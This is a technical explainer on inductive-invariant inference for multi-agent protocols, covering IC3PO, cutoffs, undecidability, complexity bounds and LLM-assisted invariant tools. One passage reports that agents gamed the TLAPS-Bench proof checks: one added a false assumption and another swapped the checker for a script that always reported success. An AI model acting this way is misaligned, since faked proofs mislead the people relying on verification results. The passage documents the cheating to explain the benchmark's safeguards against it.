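Now consider three agents, with h1 and g2 true and everything else false. This state passes every one of these statements:

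- Only agent 1 holds the token, so the safety property holds.
- Agents 1 and 3 have no grant in transit, so "some agent has no grant in transit" holds.
- Agent 1 holds the token, and agent 3 is another agent with no grant in transit.
- The token is not free, and no agent both holds it and has a grant in transit.

Agent 2 then reads its grant (take 2), and two agents hold the token. The invariant that proved the protocol safe for two agents is not inductive for three.

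If IC3PO runs the search again with three agents, ¬g1 ∨ ¬g2 involves only two of the three and becomes "no two different agents have grants in transit". Similarly, ¬h1 ∨ ¬g2 becomes "no agent holds the token while a different agent has a grant in transit". The 21 clauses for three agents form six orbits, which give the six statements in the table at the start of this section.

I4's cruder rule would have produced the same six statements from two agents, since it always uses "for all", which happens to be right here. With two agents, "no two different agents have grants in transit" and "some agent has no grant in transit" are the same condition, so the two-agent instance can't show which one to generalise. The rule fails on protocols that need "some".

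### Checking the next size, and then every size

IC3PO must detect when two agents were too few. After each successful search, it increases the number of each kind of participant by one, one kind at a time, and checks initiation and consecution for the quantified invariant on each larger instance.

For the edit token, the two-agent invariant passes initiation with three agents but fails consecution on take 2. IC3PO then repeats the search with three agents, reusing any statements that are safe to put in the first frame. The new invariant passes both checks with four agents.

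Passing the checks at four agents does not by itself show that a protocol is safe with five. Suppose someone adds an override that lets any five agents together declare the token lost, after which the coordinator marks it free. With three or four agents this step can never happen, so the search at three and the checks at four go as before. With five agents, the override can put a second token into circulation. A sensible user would start this search with at least five agents, and Goel and Sakallah advise choosing an initial size that isn't trivial for the protocol. They believe their checks are sufficient, but write that they "still do not have a formal convergence proof".

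IC3PO therefore runs one more check, which provides the guarantee for every size. It gives Z3, a solver that accepts formulas with quantifiers, the same two conditions without fixing any sizes. In the experiments, this unbounded check never failed after the finite checks had passed. IC3PO also prints the invariant in a form that Ivy can check independently.

The six statements about the edit token pass consecution with one, two and three agents, and therefore with any number. Suppose a step breaks one of the statements in a system with a thousand agents. The step involves one agent and the broken statement at most two, so we can delete all the others. The remaining agents satisfied all six statements before the step, because a "for all" statement that is true of a thousand agents is true of any three of them. The step is still legal, because the rules for granting, taking and releasing don't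 depend on any other agent. The same failure would therefore occur with three agents or fewer. With the five-agent override, the same argument requires checking up to seven agents, so a check at four could not be conclusive.

This is a simple case of a general result about effectively propositional logic (EPR), a restricted form of first-order logic. If an EPR formula has a solution, it has one whose size depends only on how many things the formula requires to exist. Shoham explains in *Synthesizing Universally-Quantified Inductive Invariants* that a solver can therefore always decide whether a "for all" invariant is inductive for a system described in EPR. Some of the invariants that IC3PO finds fall outside EPR, and Z3 might run forever when checking them.

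### ToyConsensus

The edit token needs only "for all". Goel and Sakallah's main example, ToyConsensus, needs "exists" as well. In this protocol, nodes vote for values, and a sufficiently large group of nodes can decide on one. Reviewer agents choosing which of several patches to merge could use the same scheme. The protocol has two kinds of step:

- A node that has not yet voted may vote for any value.
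- If every node in some quorum has voted for a value, the protocol may decide on that value.

Quorums are groups of nodes chosen so that any two groups share at least one node. With three nodes, for example, the three possible pairs can serve as the quorums. The safety property is that the protocol never decides on two different values.

The property is not inductive on its own. It allows a state in which one value is already decided although nobody voted for it, and a quorum has voted for another. The next step could then decide on the second value too. For three nodes, three quorums and three values, IC3PO finds two further statements:

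- A₁: no node has voted for two different values.
- A₂: for every decided value, there is a quorum whose nodes have all voted for it.

Together these make the safety property inductive. If one value is decided and the protocol is about to decide another, each value has a quorum whose nodes all voted for it. The two quorums share a node, and that node must have voted for both values, which A₁ rules out. A₁ still holds after each step because only a node that has not voted may vote. This assumes that nodes never lose track of their own votes, which may not be true of LLM agents, as a later section discusses. A₂ still holds because the protocol checks for a quorum before deciding and never withdraws a vote.

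Written out in full, A₂ has the form "for all, exists, for all", because for every decided value there must exist a quorum whose nodes all voted for that value. None of IC3PO's three rules produces this pattern directly. The last "for all" comes from the protocol's description, which already defines a named condition, chosenAt(q, v), meaning that every node in quorum q has voted for v. IC3PO lets such named conditions appear in clauses as if they were ordinary variables, so the rules only have to supply "for every decided value, there exists a quorum".

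The invariant passes the checks with four nodes (and a matching set of four quorums), with four values, and finally with no fixed sizes.

Learning whole orbits also made the search much shorter. On this instance, IC3PO needed 192 solver queries and found 13 counterexamples to induction, while I4, which ignores symmetry, needed 7,814 queries and found 443.

### Cutoffs

Cutoffs offer another way to prove safety at every size, without a general invariant. A number k is a cutoff for a protocol and a safety property if safety in all instances up to size k implies safety at every size. Once a cutoff is proven, a model checker only has to explore the instances up to size k exhaustively, which the results of Xia and colleagues suggest is quick for many agent protocols.

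Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024) point out in *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* that, under this definition, any number is a cutoff if the protocol is safe at every size. For example, one agent is a cutoff for the edit token, even though a single agent could never violate the safety property. A cutoff is therefore useful only if someone can establish it without first knowing that the protocol is safe.

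Lotan and colleagues do this by showing that any violation in a large instance has a counterpart in a smaller one. The user specifies which participant to delete and how to adjust the rest of the state. A solver then checks four things:

- The adjusted version of each large initial state is a legal initial state of the smaller instance.
- Each step of the large instance corresponds to a legal step of the smaller one, or to no change.
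- A violation in the large instance is still a violation in the smaller one.
- The deletion remains possible throughout the run.

Repeating the argument reduces any violation to one of size k or less, so if there are no violations at those sizes, there are none at any size.

One example is a tree of nodes in which each node finishes once all its children have reported finishing. The safety property is that when the root has finished, every node has. In any tree with more than two nodes, one can delete a node other than the root, so checking trees of one or two nodes is enough.

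The example also shows a weakness of the unbounded check. First-order logic cannot express that a tree is finite, so a solver also considers infinite ones. In one of these, infinitely many nodes lie below the root but none is directly below it. The root has no children to wait for, so it finishes immediately and violates the property. No finite system behaves like this, but the infinite case makes any first-order invariant fail. A cutoff proof avoids the problem because it compares only finite instances.

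Goel and Sakallah use "cutoff" differently, to mean the smallest size at which IC3PO's invariant carries over to all sizes. By this definition, the cutoff for the edit token is three. Most of the protocols they tested needed between two and four of each kind of participant, but Chord, which stores data across a ring of computers, needed five nodes.

### How the tools compared in 2021

Goel and Sakallah compared IC3PO with three other IC3-based tools on 29 safe distributed protocols. One of those tools was fol-ic3, released in 2020, which searches through possible patterns of "for all" and "exists". Each tool had an hour per protocol.

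| Tool | Protocols proved safe, of 29 |
|---|---|
| IC3PO | 29 |
| fol-ic3 | 23 |
| Universal PDR | 14 |
| I4 | 13 |

The difference was largest on the protocols where IC3PO's invariant uses both "for all" and "exists". I4 and universal PDR proved none of these, which is unsurprising because neither can express such an invariant.

The perfect score somewhat overstates IC3PO's performance. The solvers make random choices, and the table reports a single run per protocol. When Goel and Sakallah ran everything ten times with different random seeds, IC3PO succeeded eight times on Chord, six times on a broadcast protocol and only twice on one consensus protocol, where fol-ic3 succeeded five times. Twelve of the 29 protocols also came from a collection that Goel maintains. Even so, IC3PO was ahead by a wide margin, and it usually produced shorter proofs than I4 or fol-ic3.

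These results are from 2021, and IC3PO is no longer clearly the strongest tool. Cao and colleagues report in 2026 that a search assisted by a language model solved protocols that IC3PO had not.

### What a proof for every size assumes

IC3PO's method relies on the agents being interchangeable, meaning that the protocol's rules treat them all alike. Agents that run on different language models and behave differently are still interchangeable if the rules allow each of them the same steps. An agent can also have a special role, as long as a variable records which agent has it. But agents are not interchangeable if a rule depends on their numbering. For example, if the coordinator always served the waiting agent with the lowest number, swapping the names of agents 1 and 2 could turn a legal step into an illegal one.

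Anything with a natural order has the same problem, including the numbered grants that some lock protocols use to detect old messages. Fixing the size of an ordered set also creates an artificial last element. If there are only four numbers, nobody can send a fifth grant, and the search may add clauses that are true only for that reason. I4 has to remove such clauses afterwards. IC3PO can instead leave ordered sets unbounded and handle them as universal PDR does, while still using the symmetry of everything else. In a separate test on 13 protocols with ordered sets, this version proved all 13 safe, compared with 10 for fol-ic3, 7 for I4 and 4 for universal PDR.

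All these tools also build their invariants only from the relations and named conditions in the model, and a poor choice of these can leave a tool unable to find an invariant. Universal PDR found no proof for the version of ToyConsensus described above, but the 29 protocols include another version for which "for all" statements are enough, and universal PDR proved that one safe in about ten seconds. If the model has no relation for some kind of message or tool call, the proof does not apply to a system in which agents use it.

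Finally, the rules must be the same at every size. If an operator adds a second coordinator whenever a team grows beyond fifty agents, a proof for the one-coordinator protocol doesn't apply to those larger teams. A proof for every size also assumes that the size stays constant during a run, unless the model allows it to change. The proof for the edit token covers a team of five and a team of five hundred, but it covers a team that grows from one size to the other only if the model includes a step in which an agent joins.

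## What no invariant search can decide

The tools in the previous section sometimes run forever, and better engineering cannot always prevent this. Some questions about protocols are undecidable, which means no program can correctly answer every instance in finite time. For others, a program can always find the answer, but in the worst case it needs an impractical amount of computation.

### Three different questions

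Someone verifying a protocol might ask any of the following:

- **Safety:** can the protocol ever reach a bad state?
- **Checking:** is this particular formula an inductive invariant?
- **Existence:** does a given language contain an inductive invariant that proves safety?

A language here is the set of formulas a tool may use, such as all "for all" statements about g and h. Padon and colleagues point out that invariant-search tools address the existence question, although users want to know whether a protocol is safe.

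A protocol is safe if the language contains a suitable invariant, but some safe protocols have none in the language. Suppose invariants for the two-agent edit token may use only the variables h1 and h2. The only such condition that allows every reachable state and excludes the violation is "not (h1 and h2)". This condition is not inductive, so the language contains no suitable invariant even though the protocol is safe.

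### Safety for any number of agents

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that verifying a protocol for every number of processes is undecidable in general, even if each process has finitely many states (recounted in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols*, 2024).

One way to see why is to build a computer out of agents. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a control unit that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols. No program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts. Each agent in a protocol can stand for one cell of the tape, storing the cell's symbol, whether the control unit is there and, if so, the control unit's state. An agent passes control to a neighbour by sending it a message.

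With N agents, the protocol simulates a Turing machine until the machine needs more than N cells. A machine that halts uses only finitely many cells, so a large enough instance of the protocol will reach the halting state. The property "no agent ever records that the machine has halted" therefore holds for every N exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could decide whether any such protocol is safe for every N could also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

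A model checker can decide whether each instance of this protocol is safe. But no program can compute, for every protocol, a cutoff, which is a number of agents that is enough to check.

Whether verification is decidable can depend on small details of the protocol. Emerson and Namjoshi proved in 2003 that it is decidable for agents in a ring that pass around a single token carrying no data, provided the property being checked does not depend on how many idle steps occur. If the token can carry one of several values, the problem is undecidable. LLM agents that pass notes along with a token would fall into the undecidable case.

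Allowing any number of agents can make a question easier to decide. Hague showed in 2011 that when any number of processes communicate through a shared register without a lock, whether they can reach a given control state is decidable, even if each process has an unlimited stack as memory. With a fixed number of processes, the same question is undecidable.

Safety can also be undecidable with a single agent if its notes can grow without limit, because a language model with external memory can simulate a Turing machine (discussed in a later section).

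### Whether a suitable invariant exists

For systems described in EPR, a solver can always check a given "for all" invariant. But Padon and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an invariant exists if the model contains even one unrestricted binary relation. A binary relation relates two things, as in "agent a is waiting for agent b". It is unrestricted if the model does not require it to have a particular structure, such as an ordering.

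Their proof uses counter machines. A counter machine follows a list of instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another instruction if the counter is zero. Two counters are enough to imitate any Turing machine, so halting is undecidable for counter machines too. Given a counter machine M, Padon and colleagues construct a system with these rules:

1. Each step of the system carries out one step of M.
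2. A third counter starts at 0, and each step either adds 2 to it or subtracts 2 from it.
3. The safety property is that the third counter is never 1.

The system is safe whatever M does, because the third counter is always even. But whether it has a "for all" invariant depends on M.

If M halts, the system can reach only finitely many combinations of instruction and counter values. A long enough formula can list them all, and that list is an inductive invariant.

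If M never halts, the third counter can reach arbitrarily large even values. An invariant would have to allow these values but exclude the corresponding odd ones, from which repeated subtraction leads to 1. The model represents each counter as a chain of elements linked by the binary relation. A first-order formula of fixed size cannot distinguish a very long chain from one that is one element longer, so it cannot separate even from odd, and no invariant exists.

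An invariant therefore exists exactly when M halts, so no program can decide for all such systems whether one exists. A person can easily see why the system is safe, but the language cannot express "even".

The answer changes if the relation has more structure. Padon and colleagues also study programs that use linked lists, with a relation meaning "reachable by following the links". For these programs, it is decidable whether a "for all" invariant exists, even though safety is undecidable. If invariants may also combine "for all" with "exists", it becomes undecidable whether one exists, but checking a given invariant remains decidable.

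| Kind of system | Safety | Checking a formula | Existence of an invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of Boolean variables | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Linked lists, "for all" invariants | Undecidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Linked lists, "for all" and "exists" combined | Undecidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| One unrestricted binary relation, "for all" invariants | Undecidable | Decidable | Undecidable |

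Shoham (2018) proves in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* that no algorithm can always decide whether a system has a safety-proving invariant that uses only sums and comparisons of integers, even if the system and its safety property are also written using only these operations. A protocol that numbers its grants or counts its remaining budget might need such an invariant.

### Well-quasi-orders

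The decidable cases in Padon and colleagues' work depend on comparing states by size. With "for all" invariants, a state s is no larger than a state t, written s ≤ t, if deleting some agents from t can leave a copy of s. This comparison is a well-quasi-order if every infinite sequence of states contains a state s and a later state t with s ≤ t.

This property makes a backward search terminate. Like universal PDR, the search works back from violations, and it excludes each state it finds along with every larger state. So no state it finds later is larger than one it found earlier. A well-quasi-order allows no infinite sequence of this kind, so the search must end with either an invariant or a proof that the language contains none.

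The search for a "for all" invariant must end for the edit-token protocol because the protocol uses only facts about single agents. Each agent has a grant in transit, holds the token, does both or does neither. A state is therefore the number of agents in each of these four cases, plus the value of f. One state fits inside another if f is the same in both and none of its four counts is larger. Every infinite sequence of such states contains an earlier one that fits inside a later one, which guarantees that the search ends.

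Adding a relation for which agent is waiting for which can break this guarantee. Three agents can wait for one another in a circle, and so can four, five or any larger number. Deleting an agent from a circle leaves a line, so no circle contains a smaller circle, and no two of these states are comparable. If universal PDR needs to exclude these deadlocks, it can run forever, excluding circles of one size after another.

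Choosing a better relation can help. If the model also records which agents indirectly wait for which others, the single statement "no agent waits for itself, directly or indirectly" excludes circles of every size. Padon and colleagues use the same idea for linked lists, with reachability in place of single links.

They also show how to keep unrestricted relations by limiting how many times these may appear in each clause. This makes the existence of an invariant decidable again if the rest of the language already has a well-quasi-order. One occurrence of each relation per clause was enough to prove that a learning switch, a network device that discovers routes from passing traffic, never creates forwarding loops.

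Decidable does not mean fast. For linked lists, Padon and colleagues show that the worst-case running time exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Message queues that keep or lose messages

Unbounded message queues are the classic example of how a small change in a model can make safety decidable. In the standard model, finite-state processes exchange messages from a finite set over first-in-first-out (FIFO) channels, which deliver messages in the order they were sent.

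Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, report that when channels never lose messages and can hold any number of them, no program can decide in general whether a protocol can deadlock, or whether a given message can arrive while its recipient is in a given state. Such a protocol can again simulate a Turing machine, this time using a queue as the tape. On each pass, a process takes symbols from the front of the queue and puts them back at the end, changing only the few near the machine's head. Herbreteau and Sutre, in *Decidable Topologies for Communicating Systems*, note that one process sending messages to itself is enough for this simulation.

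The questions become decidable if every channel has a known bound, and Xia and colleagues' tool relies on such bounds. Real queues do have finite capacity, but Brand and Zafiropulo argue that the actual limit may be too large to be useful in an analysis, and that a protocol should work over channels of different capacities. A later section examines what a cap on queues leaves out.

Decidability also depends on the layout of the channels. According to Herbreteau and Sutre, reachability with perfect channels is decidable exactly when the channels form no loops, ignoring their direction. A lead agent with one queue to each worker meets this condition. Adding an unbounded queue for a worker's replies creates a loop, and most agent teams need replies.

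*Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels* (Abdulla and Jonsson, 1996) considers the same processes with channels that may lose any message at any time. Surprisingly, this change makes it decidable whether the system can reach a bad state, for any number of channels and any layout.

Their algorithm searches backwards from the bad states. It treats one state as simpler than another if the processes are in the same states and deleting messages from the larger state's queues gives the corresponding queues in the simpler one. For example, a queue containing 0, 1 is simpler than one containing 1, 0, 0, 1. The larger state can always turn into the simpler one by losing messages. So if the simpler state can reach a bad state, the larger one can too, and the search need not examine it separately.

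The search must end because, by Higman's theorem, any infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet contains a word that one can obtain from a later word by deleting letters. Ordering words this way therefore gives a well-quasi-order. If the search ends without reaching the initial state, the states it has not ruled out form an inductive invariant.

Abdulla and Jonsson tried this on the alternating bit protocol, which delivers messages in order over unreliable channels. The sender labels messages alternately 0 and 1 and repeats each one until it receives an acknowledgment with the same label. The receiver ignores messages with the wrong label. The safety property is that sending and delivery alternate, starting with sending.

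The search found that, with both parties in their starting states, a violation is possible exactly when either queue contains a 0. Two short patterns therefore describe infinitely many dangerous queue contents. Fifty-six patterns covered all 48 combinations of process states, and the proof took 0.01 seconds on a workstation of the time. The largest related protocol tested had 9,216 combinations and took 64 seconds. These times are a poor guide to the worst case, which later turned out to be as extreme as the one for linked lists.

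A model that loses messages can also be used to analyse reliable queues. Every run of a system with reliable channels is a run of the lossy version in which no message is lost, so if the lossy version is safe, the reliable one is too. But the analysis can raise false alarms. Suppose an agent's queue contains "lock the file" followed by "merge the changes". If the lossy version drops the first message, the agent merges without a lock, which could not happen with a reliable queue.

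Chambart and Schnoebelen cover systems where some channels are reliable and others are lossy. They classify exactly which channel layouts make reachability decidable, and a program can check a given layout in polynomial time.

All these results assume a finite set of messages. An LLM agent can send any text, so to apply these results a modeller must first sort messages into finitely many kinds, such as "request", "grant" and "release".

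### How many queries a finite system can take

IC3 always finishes if the numbers of agents and messages are fixed and everything else that can grow is bounded. Feldman (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Learning Inductive Invariants*, notes that deciding safety is PSPACE-complete for finite systems. As far as anyone knows, the hardest cases therefore take time exponential in the number of variables.

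*Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) proves a more specific result about algorithms like IC3. It considers any algorithm that learns about the transition relation only by choosing two formulas, α and β, and asking whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β. IC3's queries have this form. In its relative induction check, for example, α is the previous frame together with a clause, and β is that clause. When the answer is no, a solver also returns a counterexample, but an algorithm that gets only yes-or-no answers can find one with a modest number of further queries.

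Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to decide whether a short invariant exists. This theorem does not depend on unproved assumptions about computational complexity, and it holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between queries.

The proof uses a grid of 2ᵏ rows and 2ᵏ columns in which every cell is either true or false. The system visits the cells one at a time, row by row. It needs 2k + 3 variables: k for the row, k for the column and three flags. If no row is entirely true, the system ends in an error and is therefore unsafe. If some row is entirely true, the system is safe and has an invariant of at most 2k + 1 clauses.

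Suppose an algorithm makes fewer than 2ᵏ queries, and the answer to each is "no" whenever the previous answers allow it. A single step is enough to justify a "no", and that step depends on the value of at most one cell, so the "no" answers fix fewer than 2ᵏ cells. A "yes" occurs only when the previous answers force it, so it adds no constraint.

At least one row then contains no fixed cells, and setting that whole row to true produces a safe system. Every row has an unfixed cell, so setting every unfixed cell to false produces an unsafe system. Every query has the same answer in both systems, so the algorithm must be wrong about one of them.

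For k = 50, the system has 103 variables and the algorithm needs at least 2⁵⁰ queries, or about a quadrillion. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly 36,000 years.

For IC3, this means no rule for deciding which literals to drop from a clause can make the search fast on every system that has a short invariant. The bound does not cover methods that read the system's description directly. Even for those, Feldman and colleagues show that deciding whether a short invariant exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than the problems SAT solvers handle.

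They also prove a result in IC3's favour. In one example, a system stores a number in n bits, starts it at zero and only adds even amounts to it, while other variables determine which bit is the lowest. The invariant is that the lowest bit is always 0, and a simplified version of IC3 with a single frame finds it in n² queries. On a class of similar systems, algorithms that only propose complete invariants and learn from the counterexamples need exponentially many attempts. IC3 has an advantage because it can test a single clause without having the rest of the invariant.

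*Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions that make the search easy for interpolation, a related method that starts with the initial states and gradually adds more to its candidate invariant. The method finds an invariant in few iterations if the invariant has a suitably short and simple form and every state just outside it can reach a violation within a small number of steps. A state is just outside the invariant if changing one variable would put it inside.

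The edit-token protocol meets this condition. The states just outside "at most one variable is true" are those with exactly two true variables, and each can reach a violation in at most four steps, even with a hundred agents. The slowest case is an agent that holds the token while another grant to it is in transit. The agent releases one token, the coordinator grants that token to another agent, and both agents take their grants.

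### What a tool does at these limits

These results affect only whether a sound tool finds a proof. The tool may run forever, reach its time limit, or report that its language contains no invariant. It still cannot accept a false proof, because any invariant it finds must pass the same three checks.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs of particular protocols. IC3PO proved 29 protocols safe for every size, although no program can do this for every safe protocol. If a protocol with finite-state agents has a violation at some size, a model checker that checks larger and larger instances will eventually find it, given enough time and memory. But if the checker hasn't found one yet, the protocol may be safe, or the smallest violation may need more agents than it has tried.

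A timeout is similarly uninformative, because the protocol might be unsafe, or its invariant might be too long or impossible to express. If the search reports that no invariant exists in the language, the user can at least try changing the model or the protocol. If invariants could mention only h1 and h2, the remedy would be to let them mention grants in transit as well. Padon and colleagues write that the systems researchers they dealt with were willing to change their programs if the verifier clearly showed why no invariant existed.

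## Using language models to propose invariants

IC3 generalises a clause by dropping literals one at a time, without using knowledge of the protocol's purpose. A person who understands the protocol can often state the fact missing from the invariant directly, and LLMs increasingly can too. Since late 2025, researchers have built several tools in which an LLM proposes parts of an invariant and a solver or model checker tests them. The LLM helps verify the protocol but is not part of it, and the protocol may have nothing to do with AI.

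### How IC3Syn works

Cao and colleagues built IC3Syn for protocols written in TLA+, a specification language that describes states with sets and functions as well as simple variables. IC3Syn runs the standard IC3 loop on a finite instance of the protocol, but uses an LLM to write the clauses. It does this because TLA+ states don't break down naturally into true-or-false literals, so there is nothing obvious to drop when generalising a clause.

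Two model checkers do the rest of the work. Apalache turns each query into a formula for a solver, so it can find a state without listing all the others. TLC explores the reachable states one by one. The search for a clause goes as follows:

1. Apalache finds a state one step from a violation, then traces its predecessors back through earlier frames.
2. If the search reaches a state with no predecessor, IC3Syn tries to exclude it with clauses the LLM proposed earlier for other states.
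3. If none of them works, IC3Syn sends the LLM the full specification, the current bad states and lists of earlier clauses that proved true or false. It requests 10 to 15 new clauses.
4. TLC discards any clause that is false in a reachable state and counts how many bad states each remaining clause excludes.
5. Apalache runs IC3's usual checks on the most useful clauses, and those that pass enter the frames.
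6. If no clause passes, IC3Syn collects more bad states and tries again, because several examples may reveal a pattern that one does not. When Apalache can find no more, IC3Syn excludes exactly the states it has collected.

The fallback in step 6 lets the search finish even if the LLM never proposes anything useful. However, a clause that only lists states of one instance is unlikely to help with a larger instance.

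Unlike ordinary IC3, step 4 requires the LLM's clauses to be true in every reachable state of the instance. TLC would therefore reject ¬h1, the temporarily true clause that IC3 started with on the edit-token protocol. A clause that passes may still have to stay in an early frame until the clauses that support it are added.

### What happens to a wrong proposal

LLMs make several kinds of mistake when proposing clauses. The edit-token protocol provides simple examples:

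| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The clause is not valid TLA+ | It uses a variable that doesn't exist | A syntax checker rejects it |
| The clause is false in a reachable state | "Agent 1 never holds the token" | TLC rejects it, and the next prompt includes the state that disproves it |
| The clause is true but needs support | "No agent holds the token while it is free", before the frame excludes a free token with a grant in transit | The induction check fails, and IC3Syn keeps the clause for later |
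| The clause is true but useless | "The token is free or not free" | It excludes no bad state, so IC3Syn doesn't use it |

Bad proposals can waste so much time that the search fails, but they can't make an unsafe instance pass as safe, because the final clauses must still pass the three checks for an inductive invariant.

This guarantee assumes that the LLM can't alter the specification or the checker. IC3Syn accepts only clauses from the LLM, but some newer systems give an agent a workspace and tools. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) caught agents cheating on *TLAPS-Bench*, their benchmark of proofs about real-world systems. One agent added a false assumption, from which any theorem follows. Another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark's software therefore makes the specification read-only, rejects new assumptions and checks each submitted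 proof again in a fresh environment.

### Two-phase commit

Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for two-phase commit and returned any error or counterexample after each attempt. The model made 44 attempts before time ran out. Each contained 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct.

The proposed invariants repeatedly included the plausible but false claim that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if some node has not voted yes. The coordinator can also abort after a node votes yes and then crashes. A single false clause makes the whole invariant false, and the counterexample doesn't show which clause is wrong.

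The same LLM had a much smaller task inside the IC3 loop. Apalache found a state in which one node had received an abort signal although the abort flag was unset. The LLM proposed 15 clauses, and IC3Syn chose "the abort signal has gone to no node or to every node". This clause excludes the state Apalache found but still allows one in which every node has received the signal and the flag is unset, so the invariant needs at least one more clause.

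The search took seven rounds, five of which needed only clauses that were already stored. It finished in 171 seconds with two LLM calls and found 11 clauses, 8 of which were enough.

### Results on 29 protocols

Cao and colleagues tested IC3Syn on 29 protocols, with ten minutes for each and two hours for the two hardest.

| Method | Protocols solved, of 29 |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 |
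| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker LLM | 27 |
| IC3PO | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without the IC3 loop | 23 |

The loop clearly helps with hard protocols. The weaker model inside it solved more protocols than the stronger model alone, including two-phase commit.

For easier protocols, the loop is often unnecessary. Claude alone was faster than IC3Syn on 19 of the 23 protocols it solved, and IC3PO was faster on all 26 that it solved, taking two seconds on two-phase commit. It would make sense to try IC3PO or a direct prompt first and use IC3Syn if those fail, though IC3PO requires a specification in a more restricted language.

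Most of the protocols come from a public benchmark collection, so the LLMs may have seen invariants for some of them during training. Cao and colleagues do not test for this. Memorised invariants would inflate the scores of both the loop and the direct prompt, so the comparison between them is more informative than the perfect score.

The hardest protocol was MongoDB's procedure for changing which servers belong to a group. Its safety property is that each term, or election period, has at most one primary server. IC3Syn took 4,525 seconds, and a single induction check could take more than 400 seconds. One of the clauses it found requires that, for any two servers s and t, every quorum of s contains a server whose term is at least as high as t's or whose configuration is newer than s's. IC3PO, Claude alone, and IC3Syn with the weaker model all ran out of time on this protocol.

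### Proofs for every size

All these IC3Syn results are for finite instances, and the clauses might fail at larger sizes, as the two-agent invariant for the edit token did.

Cao and colleagues therefore proved each invariant separately in TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System. A TLAPS proof breaks a theorem into small steps, which TLAPS turns into logical formulas and sends to automatic provers. The proof covers any number of participants.

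For the edit token, the natural approach is to check each of the six quantified statements against each of the three kinds of step, which gives 18 small proofs. One proof shows that taking the token preserves "no agent holds the token while a different agent has a grant in transit". If agent x takes the token while a different agent y has a grant in transit, then x and y both had grants in transit before the step, which another of the six statements rules out. This argument works for any number of agents.

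LLM agents wrote most of the TLAPS proofs with little human help, and TLAPS confirmed that all 29 invariants hold at every size. For the MongoDB protocol, IC3Syn had added 15 clauses, which Cao and colleagues first cut to 7 by removing redundant ones. The proof still ran to more than 3,000 lines, none written directly by a person.

By November 2026, agents could often find the invariant as well as write the proof. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 properties in the hardest part of TLAPS-Bench, which covers 12 specifications, in at least one of three runs. Cheng and colleagues had already moved most of the easier specifications out of this set because agents could prove them. Those removed include two-phase commit, several versions of Paxos and simple locks, which are more similar to the edit-token protocol than anything in the hard set.

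In most failed attempts, the model lacked a strong enough invariant or never connected the lemmas it had proved to the target. A good abstraction could make a large difference. For ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines without proving either of two properties about leaders. GPT-6 Astra proved both by treating both recorded votes and acknowledgements in transit as claims of support for a leader. The edit-token invariant similarly counts grants in transit and held tokens together.

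### The same approach in hardware

Similar work on hardware gives a better idea of how well the approach handles large designs. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs propose lemmas for 94 verification tasks. A model checker discarded the lemmas it could disprove, then searched the rest for a set that made the property inductive. Together, all the combinations of model and prompting method solved 82 tasks, and the best single combination solved 68.

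The prompts included worked examples, and 17 of the 94 tasks were among those examples. Another 25 were variations on them. The score on the remaining 52 tasks is 46, so copying doesn't explain the result.

Peled and colleagues told the LLMs which lemmas had failed but did not show them the counterexamples. In earlier experiments, including counterexamples had worsened the results, possibly because it made the prompts very long.

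*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind rIC3, gets around this by removing irrelevant signals from each counterexample and letting the LLM look up the values it needs. The LLM adds candidate facts, called helper assertions, to the design's source code. CIll first searches for short runs that violate these assertions, then tries to prove them with IC3 and k-induction. If the proof fails, the LLM receives a counterexample to induction and revises its assertions. CIll keeps no frames of its own, so it relies on the LLM to propose facts that always hold.

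In one small example, the missing invariant is r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, where each r is a register. An LLM can write this in one line, but the number of clauses needed to express it over individual bits grows exponentially with register width.

Su and colleagues tested CIll on 76 checks of three processors, all of which had defeated conventional tools for five hours.

| Processor | Checks left unsolved by conventional tools | Proved by CIll |
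|---|---|---|
| NERV | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | 38 | 38, one of them over the time limit |
| SERV | 33 | 0 |

The PicoRV32 checks replace multiplication and division with simpler operations, and CIll proved none of the versions with the real arithmetic. SERV processes numbers one bit at a time, so the shortest run that disproves a false helper can take nearly 100 cycles. The search for short violations misses these runs, so CIll keeps trying to prove the false helper without ever accepting it or finishing.

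Putting the LLM inside IC3 can also work for hardware. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) solved 10 of 14 benchmarks within an hour each, compared with 5 for rIC3. In one example, two copies of a controller must finish at the same time. Ordinary IC3 learned that the first copy had not finished, which soon stops being true. The agent proposed that both copies are in the same state, which remains true and explains why they finish together.

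The newest results make the value of the IC3 loop less clear. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, compared several methods using the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 587 properties from 13 families of hardware designs. The scores are averages over the families:

- Their own system, AFRA: 80.5%
- The model in an ordinary coding agent with access to a prover: 36.4%
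- CIll: 25.3%
- Agentic-IC3: 14.1%

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the IC3-based methods. CIll and Agentic-IC3 both scored zero on one of the 13 families because they could not read it, and Ding and colleagues had to rebuild Agentic-IC3 from its description. Still, a recent model that can call a prover may be able to break the problem down well enough by itself. The direct prompt that Cao and colleagues tested gave an older model much less help.

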